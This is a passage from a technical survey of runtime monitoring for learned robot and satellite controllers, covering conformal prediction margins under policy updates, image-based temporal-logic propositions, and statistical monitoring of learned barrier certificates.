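| Barrier network, recovery | 92 | 2 |

The expected number in the middle column is about 95, and 92 is within normal chance variation for 100 runs. The last column is harder to judge, because a monitor that warned in every run would also score zero.

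They also tested an indirect method on the F-16. It puts a margin around each predicted state and calculates the worst robustness possible for any trajectory within those margins. This shows which part of a rule is at risk, and when. However, the method divides the permitted error rate among the time steps. With 200 steps, each gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, so 200 runs were far too few to use it on the car. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) later avoided this division by calibrating on the largest scaled error in each run.

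Lindemann and colleagues trained separate predictors and calibrated separate margins for the two car controllers, even though both drove the same turn in the same simulator. The barrier network had the smaller margin for the lane rule, perhaps because its driving varied less.

### What a new policy does to the margin

The robustness of a finished trace, like the verdict of a passive monitor, depends only on the trace and the formula, so it remains correct when the policy changes. The margin, however, comes from runs of one particular policy. New weights produce different trajectories, so the calibration runs and the new run are no longer exchangeable, and the new error is no longer equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

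Suppose operators upload a scheduler that takes more pictures in the dark. The predictor still forecasts the old behaviour, so it overestimates the charge, and every forecast error rises by 2 points. The margin is still 4, so an error now exceeds it whenever the error under the old scheduler would have been more than 2. If the 80th smallest of the 99 calibration errors was exactly 2, the probability of this is 20%, up from 5% before the change. In one such run, the predicted robustness might be 5, and the monitor would clear the run with a lower bound of 1. With an error of 6, the true robustness would be −1, and the satellite would break the rule. The monitor's output would not show that the error rate had changed.

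A policy can learn during a run without breaking the guarantee if every run starts with the same weights and the policy learns in the same way each time. The calibration runs then already include the effects of learning, and the runs are still exchangeable even though the weights change within each one. The guarantee fails when the policy carries over what it has learned from one run to the next, as a satellite that learns in orbit would normally do.

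An alarm can also change the trajectories. If operators switch off a payload after a warning, the charge recovers for a reason that never occurred in the calibration runs, and later forecasts in the same orbit start from unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that makes only one forecast per run avoids this problem. Every run it clears continues as it would have without the monitor, so the 5% limit on runs that are cleared and then break the rule still holds.

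The effect can be much stronger if a controller uses the margin. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in which a single number x must not fall below zero. The model of the system predicts that positive commands raise x, when they actually lower it. During calibration, the policy always issues a small negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. The researchers measure the model's error in these runs and set a margin meant to cover 90% of cases. A safety filter with that margin then issues positive commands, which are the cautious choice according to the model. In every run, these commands push x below zero and the model's error exceeds the margin.

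*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this kind of change an "endogenous" distribution shift because it comes from the system's own controller rather than its surroundings.

### Calibrating again after each update

Researchers have proposed several repairs, only some of which need a known limit on how much the new policy changes things:

| Repair | Does it need a known limit on the change? | What it promises |
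|---|---|---|
| New calibration runs after each update | no | the chosen error rate, until the next update |
| A margin for a limited change in probabilities | yes | the chosen error rate for every policy within the limit |
| A margin for a limited change in each run | yes | the chosen error rate for every policy within the limit |
| Reweighted calibration runs | no, but it needs the relative probability of each run under the two policies | the chosen error rate for the new policy |
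| A margin adjusted after every run | no | the chosen error rate in the long run |

The simplest of these is to collect new calibration runs. The old predictor can stay, because the proof holds for any predictor. In the example, the 95th smallest error would now be about 6 points instead of 4, and the error rate would return to 5%.

Collecting the runs over 99 orbits of 90 minutes takes just over six days, during which the policy must stay the same and the satellite has no valid margin for it. A simulator can produce the runs much faster, but it has to match the satellite. InnoCube's largest turns took much longer in orbit than in simulation, so a margin calibrated in that simulator would have left far too little room for delays.

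### A limit on how much the probabilities change

Zhao and colleagues developed their method for this kind of gap between the system at design time and the system in use. They assume that engineers know an upper bound ε on the distance between the two systems' distributions of trajectories. One distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

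With this distance, the repair is easy to derive. Choose the margin so that the old system's error exceeds it with a probability of at most δ − ε. The new system can add at most ε, so its error rate is at most δ. Their general formula then reduces to

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

With 99 runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, a limit of 0.02 on the change means setting the margin to the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. A limit of 0.04 means using the largest error. At 0.05 or above, no finite margin exists, however many runs the engineers collect, because the change alone could account for the whole permitted error rate.

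The new scheduler in the example is well beyond this point. It raised the probability of an error above 4 points from 5% to 20%, so the distance is at least 0.15. If the distance is exactly 0.15 and the engineer accepts an error rate of 20%, the formula gives p = 95 and the same 4-point margin as before, but the guarantee is now valid.

A small physical change can produce a large distance between the forecast errors in calibration and those in testing. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simulated drones flying between obstacles. They calibrated at a reference speed of 6 and tested at 5.9. For a rule about one drone in a swarm of five, they estimated the distance between the two sets of errors as 0.172. This was below the permitted error rate of 20%, so a finite margin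 existed, and the robust monitor achieved its target while the ordinary one fell short. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the same speed change, which was less than 2%, would have left no usable margin.

The 2023 study found the same pattern in a simpler test that added random noise to a recorded F-16 altitude. When the noise's standard deviation rose from 3 to 3.5 feet, the estimated distance was 0.142, and only the robust margin kept the error rate within the intended 20%.

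To validate the method, the researchers in both studies estimated the distance from runs of the changed system. They suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter when its value is unknown. This is unsatisfying for a policy update, because an operator who already has several hundred runs of the new policy can use them to recalibrate, and one who has none can only guess ε.

### A limit on how much each run changes

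In this example, it is better to limit how much the forecast error can change in each run. If engineers can prove that the new scheduler raises the error by at most 2 points in any run, they can increase the margin from 4 to 6, and the error rate is at most 5% again. Total variation gives no finite margin here because the change affects every run, if only slightly. Total variation is the better limit when an update changes one run in a hundred drastically. It is then only about 0.01, but a margin that covers the largest possible change in a run would be enormous.

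Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a per-run limit for a car that drives near a pedestrian. The car keeps a safety distance from the pedestrian's predicted path, and part of that distance is a conformal margin. After each batch of runs, the researchers recalibrate, then choose a new margin r that satisfies

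r ≥ q + β × (largest change in the car's commands)

Here q is the margin from the latest runs, and β is an upper bound on how strongly a change in the car's commands can affect the pedestrian's path. The new commands depend on r, so a program has to find an r that satisfies the condition under the commands that result from it.

In their simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car, but the predictor ignores this. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations per batch and wanted the true path to stay within the margin in 90% of them. The full method met this target throughout. When they recalibrated without the β term, almost no paths stayed within the margin in the early batches, and the share recovered only once the margin had settled. It also fell to almost zero when they kept the first calibration. Recalibration therefore isn't enough if the result immediately changes the policy again,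 because the new margin is always calibrated to the previous policy.

In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The margin started at 8 metres, and the first 200 runs gave q = 1.31. The researchers assumed that changing the margin by 1 metre could change the forecast error by at most 0.6 metres, so the smallest permitted new margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. Later updates reduced it to about 1 metre. However, every method they compared, including those without the β term, kept the quadcopter safe in every test run. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to changes in its behaviour. The margin also settled more reliably than the theory guarantees, because the convergence proof requires the value assumed to be 0.6 to be below one third.

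The difficulty with this approach is finding β. According to the 2026 paper by the same group, which extends the method to controllers that react to the measured state, the calculated value grows exponentially with the length of the run and can be very pessimistic for long runs. Engineers can estimate β from data instead, with some loss of confidence. Both papers also use a stricter guarantee, under which the error rate must hold for almost every set of calibration runs and not just on average. With a 5% error rate and 95% confidence in the calibration set, their formula requires at least 600 runs, which would take more than five weeks at one run per 90-minute orbit.

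For a neural policy, engineers also have to limit how much the old and new networks' commands differ in every state the system might reach. The weights alone rarely provide such a limit. An engineer could enforce one by running both networks and keeping the new network's command within a fixed distance of the old network's. This is possible for wheel torques like InnoCube's, but it would not help a scheduler that chooses between charging and taking a picture, because there is no intermediate command between the two.

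*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to agents that share a mission. *Who Moved My Distribution?* instead looks for a margin at which the behaviour stops changing, so that the controller using the margin produces the same errors the margin was based on. The guarantee then applies only to the settled controller, not to earlier versions.

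### Weighting old runs by their relevance

Engineers can avoid both kinds of limit if they know how likely each calibration run would have been under the new policy. They weight each run's error by the ratio of the run's new probability to its old one, so runs that have become more likely count more, and take the margin from the weighted errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies calculating these ratios as the main obstacle, especially for systems with many variables.

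If a policy chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, the ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for its decisions. A mission like those in the Colorado simulations has 90 decisions. If the new policy is 10% more likely to make each decision in a particular run, that run becomes about 5,300 times as likely (1.1^90) and may outweigh all the others. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, any run in which the new policy would have decided differently gets a weight of zero, so a large update may leave no relevant runs.

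### Adjusting the margin after every run

A policy that learns continuously in orbit never stays the same for 99 orbits, and its designers may be unable to say how much it will change. One remaining option is to adjust the margin after each run. *Conformal Policy Control* cites a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès as an example. In a simple version for a 5% error rate, the monitor raises the margin by 0.95 points if the true error exceeded it and lowers it by 0.05 points otherwise.

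These steps determine the long-run error rate. The margin rises by 2 points overall only if the number of forecast errors that exceed it is 2 more than 5% of the runs. If it goes from 4 to 6 over 1,000 runs, exactly 52 errors exceeded it, which is 5.2%. As long as the forecast errors stay within a fixed range, the margin does too, and the average error rate approaches 5%. This holds for any sequence of policies, with no assumption about exchangeability or how fast the policy learns.

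Because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, errors can come in clusters. Just after the update in the example, 20% of errors exceed the margin, and the margin rises by only 0.15 points per run on average. It needs well over a dozen orbits to gain the missing 2 points, and it rises only when a forecast misses. A delivery service may accept this, but a long-run average doesn't help a satellite whose battery dies on the first missed violation. Newer variants have the same limitation. AdaptNC adjusts how it measures errors as well as the margin, but its guarantee also concerns the long-run average, according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*.

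Each forecast also has to be checked against the outcome after the run. If operators switch off a payload after every warning, they never see what the charge would have been if it had stayed on. The margin can then be updated only from the runs that the monitor cleared, and the calculation above no longer gives the error rate over all runs.

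## Monitoring when the propositions come from camera images

A forecast of battery charge is easy to check against the outcome because the satellite measures the charge. Many robot policies work from camera images instead, and their rules concern things that no sensor measures directly, such as "the gripper holds the cup". A neural network has to infer from the image whether such a proposition is true.

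On CySat-I, a single comparison turned a voltage into a proposition, but nobody can write a rule that identifies a held cup from pixels, so a model has to classify the image. Engineers can only test that model on images for which they know the right answer, and the error rate they measure applies to similar images.

### Propositions defined by example

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets engineers define a proposition with reference images. An encoder, a network trained beforehand on many images, turns each reference image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. At each step, the monitor encodes the current camera image and measures the distance from its embedding to the nearest reference embedding. The proposition is true if this distance is at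 most a threshold ε.

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) combines these propositions with the usual operators of LTL. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, n stands for "the object is not grasped", ε is 0.409 and the rule is G n:

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearest reference | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Label for n | true | true | true | false |
| Verdict on G n | ? | ? | ? | false |

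The gripper grasps the object in frame 15, so the verdict is right. ETL also has a robustness value, which for n is the threshold minus the distance, and for G n is the smallest of the four differences, about −0.02. This number has no physical meaning, unlike 2 percentage points of battery charge.

The threshold determines what the proposition means in practice, and Kapoor and colleagues set it in two ways. Both need recordings with a known correct answer for every frame. The first picks the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances precision (the share of "true" labels that are correct) against recall (the share of truly positive frames that the model finds).

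The second uses conformal prediction. For each calibration run, it takes the largest distance among the frames where the proposition is true. It then sets ε to one of the largest of these values. With an error rate of 10%, at least 90% of new runs will have no missed positive frames, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

This guarantee limits false negatives but not false positives, so its usefulness depends on the formula. If c means "the robot is close to the obstacle", it limits the chance that a monitor for G ¬c misses a violation. For F a, "the robot eventually reaches the goal", the dangerous mistake is a false positive, and a lenient threshold makes that more likely. For "always holding the cup", the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed drops. To limit missed drops, an engineer would have to calibrate a separate proposition for an empty gripper.

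### From a simulated car to real robot arms

The first test used 100 simulated runs of a car seen from above, 40 for calibration and 60 for testing. The simulator supplied the car's true position.

| Proposition and threshold | Precision | Recall | Frames labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal, best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
| At the goal, conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| Near the obstacle, best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
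| Near the obstacle, conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 | 96.5% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks because these figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 95% of the time. The precision for the obstacle matters more, because in almost a third of the frames labelled "near the obstacle", the car was not near it. The monitor was right in every run for the rule that the car must reach one goal and then another.

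On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two methods that detect unfamiliar images. ETL's scores ranged from 0.961 for picking up and placing an object to 0.593 for sorting blocks by colour.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested ETL on recordings of real robot arms. In five tasks with several phases, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models. ETL got the order of the phases right in four of the five tasks.

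A separate test on 15 recordings shows that a monitor can score well on a formula even when one of its propositions is useless. The rule was that the gripper must hold an object and later release it. The monitor got the order right in every recording, but its precision for "released" was 0.162 with a recall of 1, and it labelled only 16.3% of frames correctly, which means it labelled almost every frame "released". All the recordings contained a grasp followed by a release, so the monitor could not fail once it had detected the grasp.

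This happened because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release, so a single image can't show the difference. An engineer could instead use the past-time operator "once" to define "released" in temporal logic as "the gripper is open, and it once held an object". The encoder would then only have to detect "open" and "holds".

### One false label

Suppose a robot must hold a cup throughout a short trip. The rule is G h, where h stands for "the gripper holds the cup", and a reflection confuses the model in the third frame:

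| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper really holds the cup | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Label for h | true | true | false | true | true |
| Verdict on G h | ? | ? | false | false | false |

The monitor evaluates the formula correctly, because the labels it received do violate G h. But a verdict of "false" is permanent, so the correct labels in frames 4 and 5 can't reverse it. If the cup does fall in frame 3 and the model misses it, the monitor can still detect the violation in frame 4, as long as the cup is still on the floor. For F p, a single false positive for "the cup is on the table" makes the verdict permanently true.

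Small error rates therefore add up over a run. If the model mislabels 1% of frames independently, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 frames is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). An engineer can weaken the rule to

G F[0,2] h

which fails only after three "not held" labels in a row. With independent errors, the probability of a false alarm falls to about 0.01%. However, the monitor now ignores real drops of one or two frames and detects longer ones two frames later. It also gains much less if the errors are not independent, and a reflection may well last for many frames.

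In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) prove a more general limit for monitors that receive a damaged trace, for example from a Mars rover over a radio link. A verdict is trustworthy if the monitor gives it only when the undamaged trace would lead to the same verdict. If any reading can change into any other, no verdict is trustworthy for any formula that has more than one possible verdict. The possibility of a single such change is enough, and the result also applies to a model that might mislabel any frame.

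Narrower assumptions about the errors can make some verdicts reliable. If the model sometimes overlooks a drop but never invents one, a verdict of "false" on G h is trustworthy, while "?" is not. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) provides a logic for stating such claims, including that a rule is broken however the readings were damaged and whatever happens next. For learned propositions, the assumption is hard to justify, because tests can show that a model rarely invents a drop but not that it never does.

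### Estimating distances instead of yes or no

Errors do less damage when the model estimates a quantity. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate quantities such as the free space in front of a robot from small overhead images. They proved that the error in a formula's robustness is at most the largest error among the estimates the formula uses, because "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" only select the smallest or largest of their inputs. If every estimate is within half a metre of its true value, so is the robustness, however complicated the formula.

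A longer time interval still makes the problem harder, because the largest of 17 errors is usually bigger than the largest of two. Hoxha and colleagues compared two monitors on a simulated crossing with pedestrians, using conformal margins with a 10% error rate. One estimated the free space at each step and combined the results, while the other directly estimated the smallest free space over the whole interval.

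| Interval covered by the rule | Margin, step by step | Margin, whole interval at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 readings | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 17 readings | 2.25 | 0.56 |

These margins apply to one randomly chosen moment per run. To cover every moment of a run, the 0.56 margin had to rise to 5.61. The monitor could then certify only 37% of moments as safe, down from 87%, although the rule held at nearly all moments.

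Both monitors also reached the intended 90% on recorded traffic from Waymo. That test used simple overhead images generated from the vehicles' recorded positions, so it does not show how well the monitors would perform with glare or a dirty lens.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

Learned propositions can also guide a robot before it acts. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, train a policy on demonstrations of single behaviours and give it a longer LTL instruction only when it is running. Each decision has four steps:

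1. The policy generates several short action sequences for the current situation (32 in one test).
2. A second network predicts which propositions will hold after the next change in any of them, if the robot starts with that sequence.
3. An automaton built from the instruction keeps track of progress. A program scores each sequence by how close to completion the predicted change would bring the automaton.
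4. The robot carries out the best sequence, and the automaton moves on according to the propositions that actually hold afterwards.

An automaton state d steps from completion has value γ^d, where γ is a number below 1. For the instruction "open the drawer, then switch on the light" with γ = 0.9, the starting state is two steps from completion and has value 0.81. Opening the drawer leads to a state with value 0.9. A sequence with an 80% chance of opening the drawer scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.819, so the robot tries the first.

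Zoellner and colleagues use predictions because robustness doesn't help here. The proposition "the light is on" has the same robustness value whether the arm has just missed the switch or is moving away from it.

| Test | Training data | Instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving between coloured regions | 10,000 trips to a single region | 100%, for sequences of up to five regions and three more complicated instructions |
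| Simulated arm, six combined instructions | six hours of human play | 94.3% on average |
| Same arm, three tasks with an added safety rule | the same | 92.7% on average |
| Real arm, pouring left and right in turn | 130 demonstrations | 5 of 5 trials |

On the three complicated instructions in the first test, the best competing method succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs. The safety rules in the third test, such as keeping out of a region, do have a useful robustness value, which the software used to adjust the chosen actions. Without that adjustment, only 14% of runs completed the task and obeyed the rule. The pouring instruction requires the robot to alternate forever, so the researchers stopped each trial after three full cycles.

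On single tasks with the simulated arm, two of the competing methods planned motions that satisfied the formula in every trial, but the arm often failed to produce the planned result. For example, the plan included a drawer closing but not the movements that would close it.

### No guarantee for the chosen action

These success rates mostly leave out the labelling problem. The policy for the simulated arm used camera images, but the labels came from the simulator's record of the drawer and the light. On the real arm, software tracked the position and angle of a cracker box and calculated the labels from them. "Poured left" presumably meant that the box had tilted over the left bowl, whether or not anything came out.

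If the labels came from a less reliable source, a single error could make the robot fail an instruction. For example, if a label wrongly marks the drawer as open, the automaton advances, the robot moves on to the light, and nothing sends it back to the drawer.

Zoellner and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee the robot will satisfy every instruction, because it looks only one change ahead. The method also favors safe actions without requiring them. A state in which the instruction has already failed is worth 0. When the robot is one step from completing the instruction, a sequence with a 95% chance of finishing and a 5% chance of breaking the rule scores 0.95. A harmless sequence that makes no progress scores 0.9, so the robot chooses the riskier one.

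The scores can be wrong even if each prediction is right, because the software treats the propositions as independent. Suppose a movement will open either the drawer or the door, each with 50% probability, but never both. The software assigns a 25% probability to both being open, which matters if the instruction forbids that combination.

A new policy doesn't affect the automaton, but it may make the second network's predictions outdated. That network learned what eventually followed each short movement in the demonstrations, and a retrained policy may begin with the same movement and then do something else.

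### When the shared encoder changes

A robot's policy usually has its own image encoder, and a monitor that reuses it needs little extra computation. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) calculate a robot's progress through a task as a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations. Their monitor raises an alarm when progress falls too far behind that of a typical successful run. It is 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors that run a separate large model. In simulation, it gave a failed run a higher alarm score than a successful one about 79% of the time.

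As with BetterNet, the disadvantage is that an update to the policy can make the monitor's output wrong even if the robot behaves exactly as before. Suppose that retraining makes every number in the embeddings 20% larger, and the policy's next layer divides by 1.2 to compensate. All the distances in the ETL example also grow by 20%, so the second one rises from 0.374 to 0.449, which is above the threshold of 0.409. G n then becomes false two frames before the gripper grasps anything, even though the camera images and the monitor's code and formula are unchanged.

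If the monitor has stored only the old reference embeddings, the result is worse, because it compares embeddings from two different encoders. Engineers should therefore keep the reference images and encode them again after each update. They also have to choose a new threshold, but they can reuse old labeled recordings for this. The labels remain correct because whether the gripper held the cup in a recorded frame does not depend on the encoder.

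Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor is similarly easy to refit, because it is trained only on successful runs and the time remaining in each. However, their definition of normal progress depends on the average length of those runs. If a new policy is just as reliable but 30% slower, it will seem to be falling behind even if its progress is estimated perfectly.

None of this is quick enough for a policy that learns during a run. Keeping a frozen copy of the encoder would be, because the policy could adapt one copy while the monitor kept using the other. *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses a similar arrangement within a single monitor, adapting one image encoder during training and leaving a separate copy fixed. A second encoder needs extra memory and computing time, which may be hard to find on a small satellite.

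A frozen encoder always gives the same image the same label, but the policy influences which images the encoder receives. A new policy might approach the cup from a side where the gripper hides it, and the old error rate would no longer apply. Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison of monitors indicates how large such an effect can be. A monitor that used only a general-purpose encoder's output from the camera images scored 0.881 when it had been trained on all the tasks, but 0.667 on tasks it had not seen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

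Sharing an encoder also creates a common point of failure. If the encoder can't distinguish a held cup from one just behind the gripper, the policy may continue without the cup and the monitor may not detect the error. Detection may still be possible, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a policy's activations often contain signs of failure when its actions are going wrong. But retraining rewards only better actions, so those signs may be lost. A frozen copy would preserve them, but it would also preserve any existing inability to distinguish the two cup positions. Checking the grasp itself therefore requires another source, such as a force sensor in the gripper.

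## A statistical alarm for learned safety certificates

Engineers now train neural networks to supply parts of safety proofs. No sensor can show that such a proof is wrong in the way that a force sensor can show that a gripper has dropped a cup. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that tests one kind of learned proof while the system runs. It raises an alarm when the observed behaviour would be very unlikely if the proof were correct.

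### How a barrier certificate limits risk

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of the plant a number. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is never negative
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- from any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is no higher than its present value

If all three hold, the probability that the plant ever becomes unsafe is at most the value of B at the start. If we stop each run when it becomes unsafe, the third condition ensures that the average of B over many runs never rises above its starting value. B ends at 1 or more in each unsafe run and is never negative, so the share of unsafe runs can't exceed that starting value.

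In the simplest example from Cao and colleagues, the state is a single number x, which is safe between −1 and 1, and B(x) = x². The next state is x(1 − x²) times a random factor between −1 and 2, whose square is 1 on average. The expected next value of B is therefore x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². Starting from x = 0.4, the risk of ever leaving the safe range is at most B(0.4) = 0.16. This bound is very loose, since the true risk is zero because x stays between −0.77 and 0.77 after the first step.

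The third condition depends on the policy, because the policy's commands help determine the next state. Changing the policy's weights can therefore invalidate a barrier certificate, though it doesn't change the recoverable set of a Simplex system.

When B is a neural network, engineers train it on sampled states, and it may violate the third condition at states between the samples. Cao and colleagues trained a policy and a barrier together for a simulated oscillator, then searched for a violation. They found one at the state (0.79, −0.32), where the barrier's value was at most 0.127 but its expected value one step later was at least 0.132. Such a search may be impossible for larger systems or unknown dynamics.

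### Evidence that should not grow

A single rise in B does not show that the condition has been violated, because the condition applies only to the average. The monitor therefore has to test whether a series of rises is too large to be due to chance.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use the same kind of test for a wider class of certificates, and one of their examples shows how it works. A robot climbs a hill in small steps and sometimes slips back by one step. Its certificate is valid as long as it slips at most one time in four. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets against the certificate. With one possible stake, each slip multiplies the money by 1.3 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.9. If the robot slips exactly one time in four, the average factor is

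0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the robot slips half the time, a slip and a forward step together multiply the money by 1.17, and it typically passes 100 euros after about 60 steps.

The gambler's money measures the evidence against the certificate. Suppose the certificate is valid and the gambler stops if the money reaches 100 euros. Let p be the probability that this ever happens. Because the money is never negative, the average final amount is at least 100p. But fair or unfavourable bets can't raise the average above the initial 1 euro, so p is at most 1%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, from 1939. To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, the alarm threshold is 20 euros.

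The monitor can check the evidence after every step without increasing this probability, because the 1% already covers the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100. Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a wrong result more likely. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) reports a simulation of a rule that needed a success rate of 90% but had 89.9%. An ordinary test, repeated as outcomes arrived, wrongly accepted the rule in 190 of 1,000 runs, while two tests that allowed for the repetition never accepted it.

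### Testing the barrier at every step

For a barrier certificate, the monitor calculates the change in B at each step and updates the evidence M:

new M = M × (1 + λ × change in B)

The stake λ must be chosen before the next reading arrives. It must lie between 0 and 1/B so that the evidence can't become negative even if B falls to zero. Within this range, any rule for choosing λ from past readings preserves the false-alarm limit, but some rules detect failures much better than others.

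With the largest permitted stake, 1/B, each step multiplies the evidence by the new value of B divided by the old one, so the evidence always equals the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B keeps moving between 0.1 and 0.2, the evidence in this "direct" monitor never exceeds 2, however suspicious the pattern is.

Cao and colleagues therefore base the stake on recent changes in B, with older ones counting less, and set it to zero when B has mostly been falling. In the ideal case, the evidence doubles during each rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and stays the same during each fall, so it reaches 128 after seven rises. This works only if past changes help predict the next rise. If the certificate is valid, no stake based on past changes can increase the evidence on average.

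They tested both versions with a 5% limit, running 1,000 simulations of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table shows the share of starting states from which more than 5% of runs raised an alarm.

| System | Certificate | Direct stake | Adaptive stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number x | valid | 0% | 0% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | valid | 0% | 0% |
| The same oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | no longer valid | 18.1% | 82.1% |
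| Oscillator with learned policy and barrier | never valid | 24.0% | 79.0% |

An alarm means that the certificate is probably wrong, not necessarily that the system will become unsafe. On the disturbed oscillator, 47% of runs raised an alarm with the paper's default settings, but none became unsafe. On the system with the learned policy, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 23%.

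### A robot arm with faults

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A simulated arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and place a wine bottle on a rack. They trained a barrier for each task on 20 normal runs. They then introduced six faults, such as rotating every horizontal movement by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. After an alarm, the arm locked its brakes.

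| Runs with faults (180) | Left the safe area | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | 12 |
| Stop at the alarm | 19 | 10 |
| Commands corrected using three extra runs per fault and task | 1 | 101 |

The alarm did not go off in any of the 30 runs without a fault. In some of the runs with a fault, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger it.

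These results used a lower threshold early in each run, which speeds up alarms but weakens the guarantee. The nominal limit on false alarms was 10% of runs, but with this setting the theorem allows them in up to about 27%. With a constant threshold and a true 10% limit, 40 runs left the safe area instead of 19. A threshold that starts high and falls reduces early false alarms, but 65 runs left the safe area.

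The barrier read 134 exact quantities from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate some of them from its cameras, and those estimates would be subject to the same errors as any learned proposition. The monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for such a robot.

### What silence means

A monitor that raises no alarm has found too little evidence of failure. That does not make the certificate valid, for several reasons.

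The failure may be too small to detect in the time available. If the robot on the hill slips 30% of the time instead of 25%, the evidence typically takes more than 900 steps to reach 100 with the stake above. At 27%, the evidence usually shrinks even though the certificate is wrong. A smaller stake would eventually reveal the problem, but Giacobbe and colleagues' bound on the time needed quadruples each time the violation halves. In one of their simulations, a controller lost 5% of its strength, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. The three versions of their monitor detected this in 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the loss was 20%, all three detected it in every run, typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations.

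The stake may also suit a different kind of failure from the one that occurs. In a simulated building that had lost some of its heating, the condition failed in only some states. A monitor that weighted all past observations equally missed this in all 50 runs, while one that gave more weight to observations from nearby states detected it in all 50. Whatever the stake, a monitor can't detect a failure in states that the plant never visits.

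Even a valid certificate permits some accidents. If B starts at 0.16, up to 16% of runs may become unsafe without contradicting it.

### Does the policy have to stay fixed during an episode?

Cao and colleagues divide operation into episodes. The policy and the barrier stay fixed within each episode, any retraining happens between episodes, and the evidence resets to 1 when a new episode starts. A policy that learns continuously in orbit would not fit this scheme, but their false-alarm proof seems to rely on weaker assumptions. The argument below is an analysis of that proof, and the paper contains no theorem for this case.

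At each step, the proof requires that the evidence is not negative, that the stake depends only on the past, and that the expected change in B is zero or less given everything observed so far. None of these requirements involves comparing policies from different steps, so the policy can change at every step, provided that each update uses only past data. The test is then whether the expected change in B is zero or less under the policy in use. If it is at every step, each bet is still fair or unfavourable, and the evidence still reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%.

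This agrees with most of the paper's assumptions. Its hypothesis already refers to the expected change given the whole history, which must now include the weights and any random numbers used in training. The disturbances must still be independent of that history. A learning policy violates the assumption that commands depend only on the present state, but the false-alarm proof doesn't use that assumption. Giacobbe and colleagues also assume a process whose probabilities stay the same over time, but their theorem limits the chance of an alarm before any step has violated the condition. This step-by-step form suits a changing policy.

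The barrier B can also change, as long as the monitor uses the same version for both ends of each step and fixes that version before the new reading arrives. If the two ends used different versions, an update that raised B from 0.2 to 0.3 in the present state would count as evidence even though the plant had not moved. Training B on a reading before scoring it would also invalidate the proof, because B could then depend on the outcome of the bet.

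The certificate's own risk bound is less robust. It still holds when the policy changes if the same barrier is valid for every policy used. If the barrier also changes, the original bound holds only if each new barrier's value in the current state is no higher than the old one's. Otherwise, a series of individually valid barriers could increase the permitted risk a little at each update without triggering an alarm, even though the monitor was working correctly.

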